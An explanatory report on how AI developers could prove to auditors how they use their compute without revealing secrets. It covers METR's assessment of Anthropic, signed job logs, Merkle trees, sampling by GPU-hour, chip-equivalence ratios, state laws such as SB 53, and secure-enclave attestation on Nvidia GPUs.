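# Proving how AI developers use their compute without revealing the work: cryptographic and hardware attestation

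## What would an AI developer have to prove about its compute, and what must stay secret?

Compute verification means checking how an AI developer used its computing power. Confidential verification aims to give an outsider that assurance without revealing the models, data or code involved. It can use cryptographic signatures, proofs about hidden data, and processors that can sign statements about the software they run. Engineers can also rerun past work to see whether the results match, or measure a data centre's electricity use and network traffic. Governments may want such checks as a basis for AI regulation or treaties, and developers may want them so that others believe their claims.

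Here, the developer is the company that makes a claim about its own compute, and the auditor is the regulator, hired firm or other state that checks the claim. Technical papers call them the prover and the verifier. A workload is one job on AI chips, such as a training run, an experiment or a batch of answers to customers. Compute is measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. Because chips differ in speed, anyone adding up GPU-hours first converts them to the equivalent hours on one reference chip.

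### An outside look at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent attempt to give the public this kind of assurance by other means. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that METR's team, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, interviewed about fifteen of its staff and took no payment.

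Anthropic showed METR metrics on the main stages of training, the training compute in each domain, benchmark scores of internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's own list, which the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, and worked from records and interviews.

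METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that neither 1.3 times nor 3 times the old rate would have surprised the team. The public part of the case rests on an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the scores give 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR's guess was that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the current speedup. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, but readers of the report cannot check that claim about Anthropic's compute.

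Readers cannot check much else either. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that the company removed a majority of the evidence its team had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right, and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. That material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a developer gets out of the same compute through better methods), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed the material to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, made the same argument in a post that Brinsa cites, but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

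The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report did not contradict the private one, but it left out enough that a regulator with only the public version would have come away with a different picture. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

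Anthropic currently tries to assure outsiders without helping its rivals by relying on trusted evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what it cannot publish for commercial reasons, and promises evaluators deep access instead, so that they can publish their evidence and conclusions. Everyone else must then trust the evaluator. According to Bot Mutiny, METR was open about the weaknesses of this arrangement: one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR could lose access in future if it criticized redactions. An evaluator also sees only what the company agrees to show. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped, midway through, a planned check of how its compute was divided between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

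Confidential verification would replace some, but not all, of this trust with evidence that outsiders can test. A developer could in principle prove how many GPU-hours a training run used, but the part that AI played in a speedup is a matter of judgement. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained quite uncertain. Signing the underlying numbers would not have resolved that uncertainty.

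### Five claims

Most work on AI chips is either training or inference. In training, the chips process a large body of data and repeatedly make small adjustments to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference uses the model to produce answers and doesn't change the weights. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of data (a token is a word or a piece of one), and inference takes two per weight for each token the model reads or writes. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 4.2 million GPU-hours at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip. An exchange of 1,000 tokens with the finished model would take one chip half a second.

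Training and inference are hard to separate in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes many attempted answers and learns from their scores. Much of the compute goes to writing those answers, which is inference done for the sake of training. Anyone who writes a rule about "training compute" has to decide whether to count it.

A developer might want to prove, or a rule might oblige it to prove, claims of these types:

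(A) This job ran this code on these chips. For example, on March 3 the developer ran the exact version of a safety test that the regulator had approved, using 64 chips in a named data centre.

(B) The developer spent no more than a stated number of GPU-hours on a category of work, such as 5 million on training new models in the third quarter.

(C) This model came from the declared data, code and compute. For example, a developer might have to prove that the model it now sells took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that its training data contained none of the virology papers on an agreed list.

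(D) No undeclared workloads ran. For example, the developer's record for May lists 41,000 jobs, and no other job of significant size ran that month.

(E) A stated share of the compute went to AI research, and AI agents did a stated share of that research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's own figures of both kinds and proposes that the public track how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers allocate compute.

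Claim A concerns a single event that the developer wants to show. Claim D is much harder to prove because it concerns the absence of events, and two of the other claims depend on it. If a rule sets a minimum, such as 500,000 GPU-hours for safety research, the developer can point to enough declared workloads to meet it and keep the rest of its record private. The developer then has an incentive to pad the record with pointless jobs. Under a maximum, as in claim B, it has an incentive to leave jobs out, so even a perfect proof about every declared job does little to show compliance unless claim D also holds.

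Shares have the same weakness. A developer might declare a million GPU-hours, of which 300,000, or 30%, went to capabilities R&D, the research and development that makes AI systems more capable. If it left out another 250,000 GPU-hours, all spent on capabilities R&D, the true share would be 44%.

### Accurate, compliant, complete

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the auditor's task in a way that fits these claims well. The working paper draws on existing literature and 18 expert interviews. It concerns treaties between states, but the same logic applies to a regulator and a firm.

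The auditor has to verify that the developer's declarations about its use of compute are accurate, compliant and complete. They are accurate if the trained models and their outputs were produced in the way the developer claims. They are compliant if the models, data and code have the properties that the rule requires, such as an acceptable result on a safety test. They are complete if there are no undeclared uses, which means that the declarations must account for the use of all known AI data centres, and nobody may have a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips that could be used for violations.

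Each condition can fail while the others hold. Suppose a rule requires any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to pass a test of whether it can help with weapons of mass destruction, and a developer declares a run of 8 × 10²⁵ operations. If the run really took 1.1 × 10²⁶, the declaration is inaccurate. If the developer accurately declares 1.1 × 10²⁶ but skips the test, it has broken the rule. If the run did take 8 × 10²⁵ but the developer then trained the same model for another 4 × 10²⁵ operations at a site missing from its record, the declared figure is accurate and under the threshold, but the model's actual total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is over it.

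Claims A and C are mainly about accuracy, and claim D is entirely about completeness. Claims B and E require both, and they also require a definition of the category that the developer and auditor interpret the same way, which cryptography cannot provide.

Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of AI chips over multiple months. This makes it workable to require a complete record, because the record can leave out small jobs, such as a researcher's afternoon on eight chips. They also concede that a rule may fail to achieve its purpose even when compliance is verified. For example, proof that a model took fewer than X operations to train doesn't show that a limit of X operations makes anyone safer.

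### What must stay secret

The model's weights are the most obvious secret, because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. A hundred billion weights at two bytes each take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

The architecture (the arrangement and size of the model's parts) and the training algorithms take up far less space and may be worth more to a rival, which could use them in its next model. They also leak more easily. A single line in a configuration file can reveal a training method that took months of experiments to find, and an auditor who knows how many chips a run used, for how long and with how much memory can estimate the model's size. Training data may be expensive to build, or licensed on terms that forbid the developer to pass it on. Customers' prompts are the customers' secrets, and contracts and privacy law may leave the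 developer with no right to show them to an auditor.

Sometimes the allocation of compute is the secret. If rivals learn that a developer has moved a fifth of its chips from one stage of training to another, they learn where it expects the next gains. It is less clear how much secrecy is reasonable here than it is for weights. Anthropic treats compute information as commercially sensitive, yet it has published a snapshot of how it divides its own compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how that outside research group estimates the compute that five large developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, use for research and development and for inference. The group counts the compute developers use, rather than what they own, because some rent much of their capacity from cloud companies. A cloud company knows how many chips each tenant rents, so the total is harder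 to conceal than the breakdown.

What must stay secret also depends on who would see it. METR read figures that the public is not allowed to see, and a company might show its own government information that it would never show a foreign one. Where the developer trusts the auditor with everything, an ordinary audit under a confidentiality agreement is enough for much of the work. The cryptographic tools are worth using where the developer does not trust the auditor, or where people who trust neither the developer nor the auditor need to rely on the result.

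### The cryptographic building blocks

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces 32-byte hashes. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. No published method can find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, or recover an unknown input from its hash except by guessing. A developer can therefore give an auditor the 32-byte hash of its 200-gigabyte weight file. If the developer later presents a file with a different hash, the auditor knows it is not the same file.

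A commitment lets a developer fix a piece of data now and reveal it later, or never. Suppose a training run took 12,400 GPU-hours and the developer wants to fix that figure on the day the run ends. If it published the hash of "12,400" alone, an auditor could hash every whole number up to a million within seconds and find the match. So the developer joins a long random number to the figure, publishes the hash of the combination, and keeps the figure and the random number secret. To open the commitment a year later, it reveals both to the auditor, who recomputes the hash. The developer cannot pass off 9,000 as the original figure, because it would have to find another random number that gives the same hash when joined to 9,000.

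A Merkle tree extends this to many records. With eight job records, the developer hashes each one, then combines and hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. It gives the root to the auditor. To prove later that record 3 was among the eight, the developer shows that record, the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The auditor uses these to recompute the root and checks that it matches the one received earlier. The proof needs three accompanying hashes for eight records and only twenty for a million. The other records stay hidden, provided that each includes its own random number, which prevents the auditor from guessing a record's contents and checking the guess against its hash. The developer can't change a record afterward without changing the root, but the auditor can't tell from the root whether the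 developer left a job out.

A digital signature ties a statement to whoever made it. The signer holds a private key and gives out a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a short value, the signature, from the message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message. If a developer signs a Merkle root with the date September 30 and somebody changes the date to October 1, the check fails. A false statement still passes the check if it is properly signed.

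An attestation is signed with a private key that the chip maker puts into the chip and that the chip's owner should not be able to read. When the chip loads a program, it hashes the software and its settings to produce a measurement. It signs the measurement together with a random number that the auditor has just sent, so the developer cannot reuse an old statement. An auditor who has built the approved safety test from its source code knows which measurement to expect. If the chip returns that measurement signed with a genuine key, it loaded that program. For secret workloads, the chip also needs a secure enclave, an area that shields code and data from the machine's operator.

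A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. In the textbook example, a colour-blind auditor has two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. The developer wants to prove that they differ without revealing which is which. The auditor puts both behind her back, either swaps them or leaves them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. A developer who can see the colours always answers correctly, while one who is bluffing has an even chance in each round and less than one chance in a million of getting twenty rounds right. After twenty correct answers, the auditor is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red. In a compute audit, the secret might be a list of GPU-hours that the developer has committed to, and the statement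 might be that they add up to less than 5 million. Practical proofs don't require repeated questions, because the developer can compute a proof as a file and send it to the auditor.

### Who might cheat, and how hard

Whether a tool suffices depends on what the developer would do to deceive the auditor. A cooperative firm wants its figures to be right, but a team may forget to label its jobs, a spreadsheet may count a cluster twice, or a manager may tidy up last quarter's numbers. Signed, dated records deal with much of this, even if the firm's own software produces them.

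A firm with a commercial motive to cheat is a harder case. Baker and colleagues observe that competition gives even well-meaning actors an incentive to neglect risks that fall on others. Such a firm might label research as customer service, leave a cluster out of the record or rent chips through a subsidiary. It runs the machines and writes the software that keeps the log, so its own signature on the log proves little. An attestation is stronger evidence because the signing key is inside a chip made by another company, and the firm would have to attack that chip physically or through a security flaw to forge one. Any employee who knows about the scheme could also expose it, and because the firm could be taken to court for fraud and has much to lose, a modest chance of discovery may be enough to deter it.

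A state can also take chips apart in a laboratory to extract their keys, and a single extracted key may let it sign any measurement it likes. It can order a chip maker on its territory to build in a back door, build a data centre that appears in no record, and punish whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues aim for verification that works against states determined to conceal violations. They propose combining up to six largely independent layers, from security features in chips to interviews with staff. In 2025 they expected that the layers that rely on chips and attached devices could be circumvented until research made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but their value depends on how many accomplices a violation requires and how loyal those accomplices are.

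States also have reason to fear the auditor. A device that taps the network between AI chips to check a declaration could be used to steal the model weights, so Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet such devices before anyone installs them.

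## How would a signed record of compute use work?

To keep a signed record, a developer logs its jobs, gives the auditor a short value that would no longer match the log if anyone changed it, and publishes totals. The individual entries stay private until the auditor asks to see some of them. A developer could start such a record with the tools it already has, because it needs no special hardware or new mathematics. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, noted that many large companies had already built systems to track their own compute, although they had no generally accepted accounting standard to follow.

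### From log entry to signed root

When a job ends, the scheduler (the software that assigns jobs to chips) writes a log entry with the job's owner, the type and number of chips, the start and end times, the model involved, and pointers to the code and data. One entry might record that a researcher used 512 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) for 24 hours from 9 a.m. on March 3, or 12,288 GPU-hours. The pointers should include hashes of the code and data, because the developer could later put a different file under the same name, and its hash wouldn't match.

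The developer then adds a random number to each entry and commits to all the entries in a Merkle tree. It can also store the total GPU-hours of the entries below each branching point at that point. An auditor who follows one entry up to the root can check that the published total includes that entry's hours.

Next, the developer signs the root and sends it to the auditor. The auditor adds a signature and the time of receipt, so that the date doesn't depend on the developer's clock. This receipt proves that the record existed by then, but not that the scheduler wrote the entries when the jobs ran. A developer that sent one root a year would have months to alter the entries. If it sends one every day, it has to describe each job before it knows the quarter's totals. Each day's statement should also contain the previous day's root, so that the developer cannot later drop or replace a day. The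 developer can correct honest mistakes with a new entry that refers to the old one.

Once the auditor holds the root, the developer publishes its totals and the auditor picks entries for the developer to open. The order matters because a developer that knew the selection in advance could make only those entries accurate. The technical proposal *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* follows this pattern: the auditor receives signed hashes, the developer keeps the readable records, and a random subset is opened later. The proposal adds a computing environment for examining the opened material. The auditor relies on it to produce an accurate disclosure in an agreed format, and the developer relies on it to reveal nothing else. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest simpler protections, such as showing sensitive material only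 to some of the auditors, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarize it for them.

The signed root and the receipt therefore show who made the record, by when, and that nobody has altered an entry since, but not that the entry was true when the scheduler wrote it. If an engineer labels a training run as customer service, the hash, tree and signature will still be valid. However, the developer has to choose the false label when the run is recorded, rather than invent an explanation afterwards, and attach it to code and data that the auditor may later ask to read.

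### Verified compute allocation disclosures

The most developed proposal for what such a record should contain comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and writes policy proposals. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls on companies to report regularly how they divide their compute, for example among AI research, safety research and customers, and to let outside auditors verify the reports. The purpose is "pacing", or delaying the arrival of more capable AI.

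Lifland argues that nearly any rule with that purpose depends on these disclosures, because a company could evade it by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. For example, if a rule made companies wait some months before using a new model internally, auditors would have to know about every internal job to check that none of them ran the model early. They would need to verify both that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation and that the company uses no other compute. A signed log helps mainly with checking the allocation. Lifland has "medium" confidence in these arguments.

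A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, turned the idea into a procedure. The company logs all its work, sorts and adds up the entries, and publishes the result, which an auditor then verifies. A signed root would fit into this procedure without changing the other steps. Every entry has the GPU-hours, the chip type and the time window. The other fields depend on the kind of work:

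| Kind of work | User | Content | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | Owner of the job | Code and datasets | The agent that started the job; jobs and agents that the job started |
| Serving customers | Account key or login | Model, tokens, transcript | Whether the exchange feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | Account key | Model, tokens, transcript | Whether it feeds into training; R&D jobs launched |
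| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model, tokens, transcript | The jobs that it monitors |

The company would not log transcripts for customers with a "zero data retention" arrangement, under which it does not keep their text. The links are useful because AI agents can start jobs themselves. If an agent launches forty experiments, an auditor who opens one can trace it to the agent, and from there to the other thirty-nine.

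Dean and Larsen give an invented example of the result. Capabilities R&D takes 64% of the company's compute and serving customers takes 19%. Safeguard classifiers, which watch for misuse, take 4%, other R&D takes 4%, and 7% is idle. The remaining 2% goes to answering customers whose exchanges the company then uses to improve its models. Counting that 2% as capabilities work raises the capabilities share to 66%. Sorting compute into these categories combines AI and human judgement, and Dean and Larsen concede that they have no precise definition of capabilities work.

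One proposal is for a public report every two weeks. It would show how compute was split between types of work, explain how the company and its auditor arrived at the figures, list the discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and estimate the error rate. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities R&D, with larger projects more likely to be chosen, so that readers could judge whether projects classified as safety look like safety work.

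Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even with that incentive. This figure is their estimate for a proposed system, and no audit has measured it. Larsen and Dean (2026), reposting the proposal on the group's blog, write that they published it relatively quickly and are not very confident in any given detail. Auditors may also be unable to deliver such a result soon. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for AI audits, and only at the highest can auditors rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

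An error of 6% would matter a good deal under the policy Larsen and Dean discuss, a 15% cap on the share of compute used for capabilities R&D. If the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, and the whole error understates capabilities R&D, a company that reported 15% could be at 21%.

### Do the hours add up?

An auditor who knows how many chips the developer has can compare the log with the hours that those chips could have worked:

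total capacity = declared use + idle time + unexplained remainder

Suppose a developer has 50,000 identical chips. Its capacity over a two-week reporting period (336 hours) is 16.8 million GPU-hours. Its log adds up to 15.1 million, and it estimates that chips stood idle for 1.2 million, or about 7% of capacity, as in Dean and Larsen's example. That leaves 0.5 million GPU-hours, or 3% of capacity, unexplained.

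Some of this remainder will be innocent. A job may crash before the scheduler writes its entry, or chips may spend ten minutes restarting between jobs. The auditor therefore has to allow some remainder, and a developer that knows the limit can hide work below it. At half a million GPU-hours every two weeks, the remainder would add up in about 17 weeks to the 4.2 million GPU-hours needed to train the 100-billion-weight model described earlier. It would make sense for the auditor to set a limit for the year as well as for each report, and to ask questions if the remainder always falls just below the limit.

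Idle time is the hardest figure in the equation to verify. Dean and Larsen include downtime, spare chips kept to replace failed ones, and new racks not yet in service. If the chips in the example were really idle for only 0.7 million GPU-hours, the developer could hide another 0.5 million GPU-hours of work by reporting it as idle time, without changing the remainder. Meter readings might expose this, since a busy chip draws far more power than an idle one.

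The capacity figure must also be correct. If the developer rents a cluster that the auditor doesn't know about, its hours are missing from both the log and the capacity figure, so the two still match. Lifland therefore expects nearly all pacing proposals to require auditors to verify a company's inventory of chips as well as its allocation. Verifying the inventory requires evidence from outside the log.

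### How many entries must an auditor open?

The balance can come out perfectly even if half the labels are wrong, so the auditor also has to look at individual entries. Suppose that a fraction *f* of them is false and that the auditor opens *n* at random. Each has a probability of 1 − *f* of being honest, so the probability that all *n* are honest is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one false entry is therefore

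1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of entries are false, an auditor who samples 300 has a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of finding at least one false entry. That probability is about the same for a log of a billion entries as for one of 41,000, which makes sampling practical for companies of this size. If only 0.1% of entries are false, the auditor has to open about 3,000 to have the same chance.

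The formula assumes that the auditor recognizes every false entry she checks. If she recognizes only half of them, 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding one, and she needs about 600 to get back to 95%. She might miss one because code can be hard to interpret, and because a researcher can make an experiment sound like safety work. Rerunning a sampled job would show whether the code gives the recorded result, but not why the developer wanted it.

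Picking entries with equal probability works poorly when jobs differ so much in size. Suppose a log has 41,000 entries totalling 10 million GPU-hours, and its only false entry labels a million-GPU-hour training run as customer service. A sample of 300 entries picked this way has a 0.7% chance of including the false one, so the auditor will almost certainly miss a lie about a tenth of the developer's compute.

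She should sample GPU-hours instead. She numbers them from 1 to 10 million, draws a number at random, and opens the entry that contains that hour. Each draw now has a 10% chance of landing on the false entry, so 30 draws have a 96% chance of finding it. In the formula, *f* becomes the false share of GPU-hours. Splitting the run into a thousand small jobs doesn't help the developer, because together they still make up 10% of the hours. Financial auditors use the same method when they sample a company's accounts by the dollar, which makes large invoices more likely to be drawn than small ones.

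The balance and the sample work better together than either does alone. If the developer logs the million-hour run as a 1,000-hour job, the auditor will rarely sample it, but the missing 999,000 hours should appear in the unexplained remainder. The developer could hide them by inflating its idle time or other jobs, though inflating a job's hours makes the auditor more likely to sample it.

The same arithmetic applies to the 30 projects in Dean and Larsen's fortnightly report. If a tenth of the compute outside capabilities R&D is mislabelled, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 draws will include some of it. If only a hundredth is mislabelled, the chance falls to 26% for a single report. But a company that mislabelled a hundredth for a year would publish 26 reports, with 780 draws in all, and would almost certainly have to describe at least one mislabelled project, though readers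 might not recognise the mislabelling from the description.

### What counts as a GPU-hour?

Most large developers have more than one kind of chip. Dean and Larsen's example of a log includes Nvidia's H100 and GB200, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium2. To add up hours across chip types, the company multiplies the hours on each type by a conversion ratio to get "H100-equivalents". If it rates a chip at 2.5 H100s, 1,000 hours on that chip count as 2,500 hours on an H100.

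No single ratio suits every job. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, but reads its memory about 1.4 times as fast. Training large models depends mostly on arithmetic speed, while producing text often depends more on memory speed. An H200 may therefore be worth one H100 for training and 1.4 for producing text. Suppose a company has equal numbers of both chips, runs all its capabilities R&D on the H200s and serves customers with the H100s. It would report that R&D takes 50% of its compute with a ratio of 1, and 58% with a ratio of 1.4. A company that wanted to report less R&D could argue for the lower ratio, or let the auditor choose the ratio and then move jobs between chips. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their ratios, so readers could at least see how the choice affects the result.

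Hours also measure how long a job occupied a chip, not how much work the chip did. One job may reach 40% of a chip's peak speed and another only 10%, so the second does a quarter of the arithmetic in the same time. If a company tunes its research code but neglects the code that serves customers, the reported split will understate research's share of the work.

Any rule about compute must also specify which activities count. If safety tests count towards a cap, a developer can free up compute for its main training run by testing less. If they are exempt, the developer has a reason to label more of its work as testing. Failed runs raise a similar problem, as does the compute that an older model uses to write training data for a new one. Counting everything would be harder to game, but it would penalize precautions that the regulator presumably wants.

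A company could evade some rules on compute use without falsifying its log. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a forerunner of the disclosure proposal from August 2026, considered requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers. A company could meet this requirement by having an outside firm use its model to generate training data and send the results back. The log would correctly record these hours as customer service. The paper's remedy was for companies to agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customers' data. Dean and Larsen include a field for whether an exchange feeds into training, but if the data returns through another firm, someone has to notice the connection before filling it in. They are especially worried about the use of external compute and the mislabelling of capabilities work, partly because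 both can happen without deliberate deception. They recommend that companies state explicitly in each report that they do neither.

### What legal weight would a signed record have?

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the disclosures where they would be punished for misreporting. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish, then move as soon as possible to something with real liability, such as financial disclosures or a rule that directly requires the reports.

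SB 53 does not require a compute log. It uses compute mainly as a threshold, covering developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must follow the frameworks they publish, so one that put fortnightly compute reports into its framework would have a legal duty to produce them. It could later withdraw the promise if it published the change and a justification within 30 days. The law also bars these developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, but it excuses false statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, which would cover many errors in sorting.

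The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is what renting the half million unexplained GPU-hours in the earlier example would cost at an assumed $2 each. The fine would hardly deter a company that spends billions on chips, though the publicity might.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. None of these requirements obliges developers to log or disclose compute. The Illinois audits may still be useful, because a developer could ask its auditors to check its compute record as well.

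In a court case, the signature would mainly help whoever accused the developer, because it would prove what the developer had said and when. The court would only have to decide whether it was true. An employee who knew the real purpose of a job could point to its entry in the log, and the developer could not claim that the entry had originally been different. The AI Futures Project thought that interviews with potential whistleblowers, backed by legal protection for them and harsh penalties for companies, might be enough to verify compute allocation within one country, though it preferred to have auditors with extensive access as well. Dean and Larsen expect that a chief executive and board who are liable for the figures will want to be sure of them, but acknowledge that executives may still lie and that staff may conspire without the leadership's knowledge.

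Somebody also has to decide who may act as an auditor, and who pays. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. Stan also reports that METR's inquiry into a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, used $400,000 worth of tokens, and that OpenAI paid for the credits. Auditors who use AI to read thousands of log entries every two weeks could also run up large bills. Brundage and colleagues want developers and auditors to disclose their financial ties, and call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

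## What does a secure enclave prove about a job that runs inside it?

A signed log contains only what the developer's own software wrote. An attestation from a secure enclave adds evidence from another company's hardware that a particular program started on a particular machine. Whether this shows that the program followed a rule depends on what the program does and how much of it the hash in the attestation covers.

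### From the key in the chip to the auditor's check

The manufacturer burns a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for it. As Gloria Z explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), this key certifies an attestation key, which signs the statements that outsiders see. Without the certificates, an auditor would know only that some key had signed a hash.

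When the machine starts, it performs a measured boot. Each piece of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware to the operating system and, in a well-designed system, the application. The chip keeps a running value in a protected register and updates it at every step:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice. The final value therefore depends on every component and the order in which they loaded, so changing one byte in any component changes it.

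The auditor sends a random number and asks for a report. The report contains the measurement, the firmware version, the random number and a short field that the program can fill with its own data, such as the hash of a result. With Intel's TDX technology, the processor first authenticates the report with a key that works only on that machine. A small Intel enclave then checks the report and signs a version that outsiders can verify.

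The auditor checks the signature and follows the certificates up to her own copy of the manufacturer's root certificate. She confirms that the manufacturer has revoked none of them, that the random number is hers and that the firmware version has no known security hole. Finally, she compares the measurement with the value she expects for the approved software. She can trust the program's own field only if all these checks pass, since any program could have written it. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) relies on this. If the approved program requests a signature only after finishing a certain computation, a valid report shows that the computation took place and what it produced.

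Intel's older SGX technology protects a single application. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the physical one with others. Ordinary software runs in such a confidential virtual machine without changes. However, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) notes that the user then has to trust an entire operating system.

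### Adding the AI chips

A CPU enclave alone has limited use for AI because GPUs do nearly all the arithmetic. Nvidia introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but it works only with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. Nvidia has published few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed the system by intercepting messages between the driver and an H100 (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025).

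Software in the virtual machine checks the GPU much as an auditor checks the CPU. It collects a chain of five certificates, substitutes its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate in case someone has tampered with the driver, and uses an Nvidia server to check whether any certificate has been revoked. It then obtains a signed report with 64 records of the GPU's firmware and settings, and downloads Nvidia's list of known-good hashes for the installed versions. The GPU fails the check if any value in the report differs from the list.

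The GPU's report covers its own firmware and settings. The training program comes from the virtual machine, so the CPU's measurement has to cover the program. The CPU's report can show an outside auditor that the virtual machine started with software that rejects unverified GPUs. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) also binds the GPU's signed evidence into the CPU's report, so the auditor can check that evidence too.

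The virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange. Inside the H100 the data is unencrypted, but a firewall keeps the machine's operator out. When Gu and colleagues scanned the GPU's control registers from outside, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. They also found that some metadata and timing signals remain visible to the operator.

Hopper's main gap is in protecting data that moves between GPUs. Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. The first software releases supported only one confidential GPU per virtual machine. A later mode supports several but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed.

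This matters more in a compute audit than in ordinary cloud computing. Chip makers designed confidential mode for customers who want to hide their data from whoever runs the machines. A developer that runs its own machines doesn't need that protection, but it may have a motive to tamper with the computation. If it can alter the data passing between GPUs, the finished model may not be the product of the attested program, even though every signature is valid.

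### From one server to a cluster

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still judged enclaves better suited to small single-GPU tasks than to full training runs, because several GPUs could not yet share one enclave. Two benchmarks soon showed that they can on Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which encrypts NVLink traffic between GPUs. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, ran confidential virtual machines with two B300 GPUs each and measured transfers of 510 gigabytes a second between the GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained and served models on eight B200s in a single server.

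The switches that carry NVLink traffic are still outside the attestation. Fabric Manager, the program that sets them up, runs on the host machine rather than in the confidential virtual machine. Yin and Wang found that a user can verify the virtual machine, the GPUs and the apparent health of the connection, but not Fabric Manager's version, its configuration or the switches' routing tables. In a compute audit, the host usually belongs to the developer. Encryption should still prevent the host from reading the traffic or altering it undetected, but the auditor has no signed evidence of how the switches connect the chips. Yin and Wang suggest moving Fabric Manager into a separate attested virtual machine and having it sign the routing tables.

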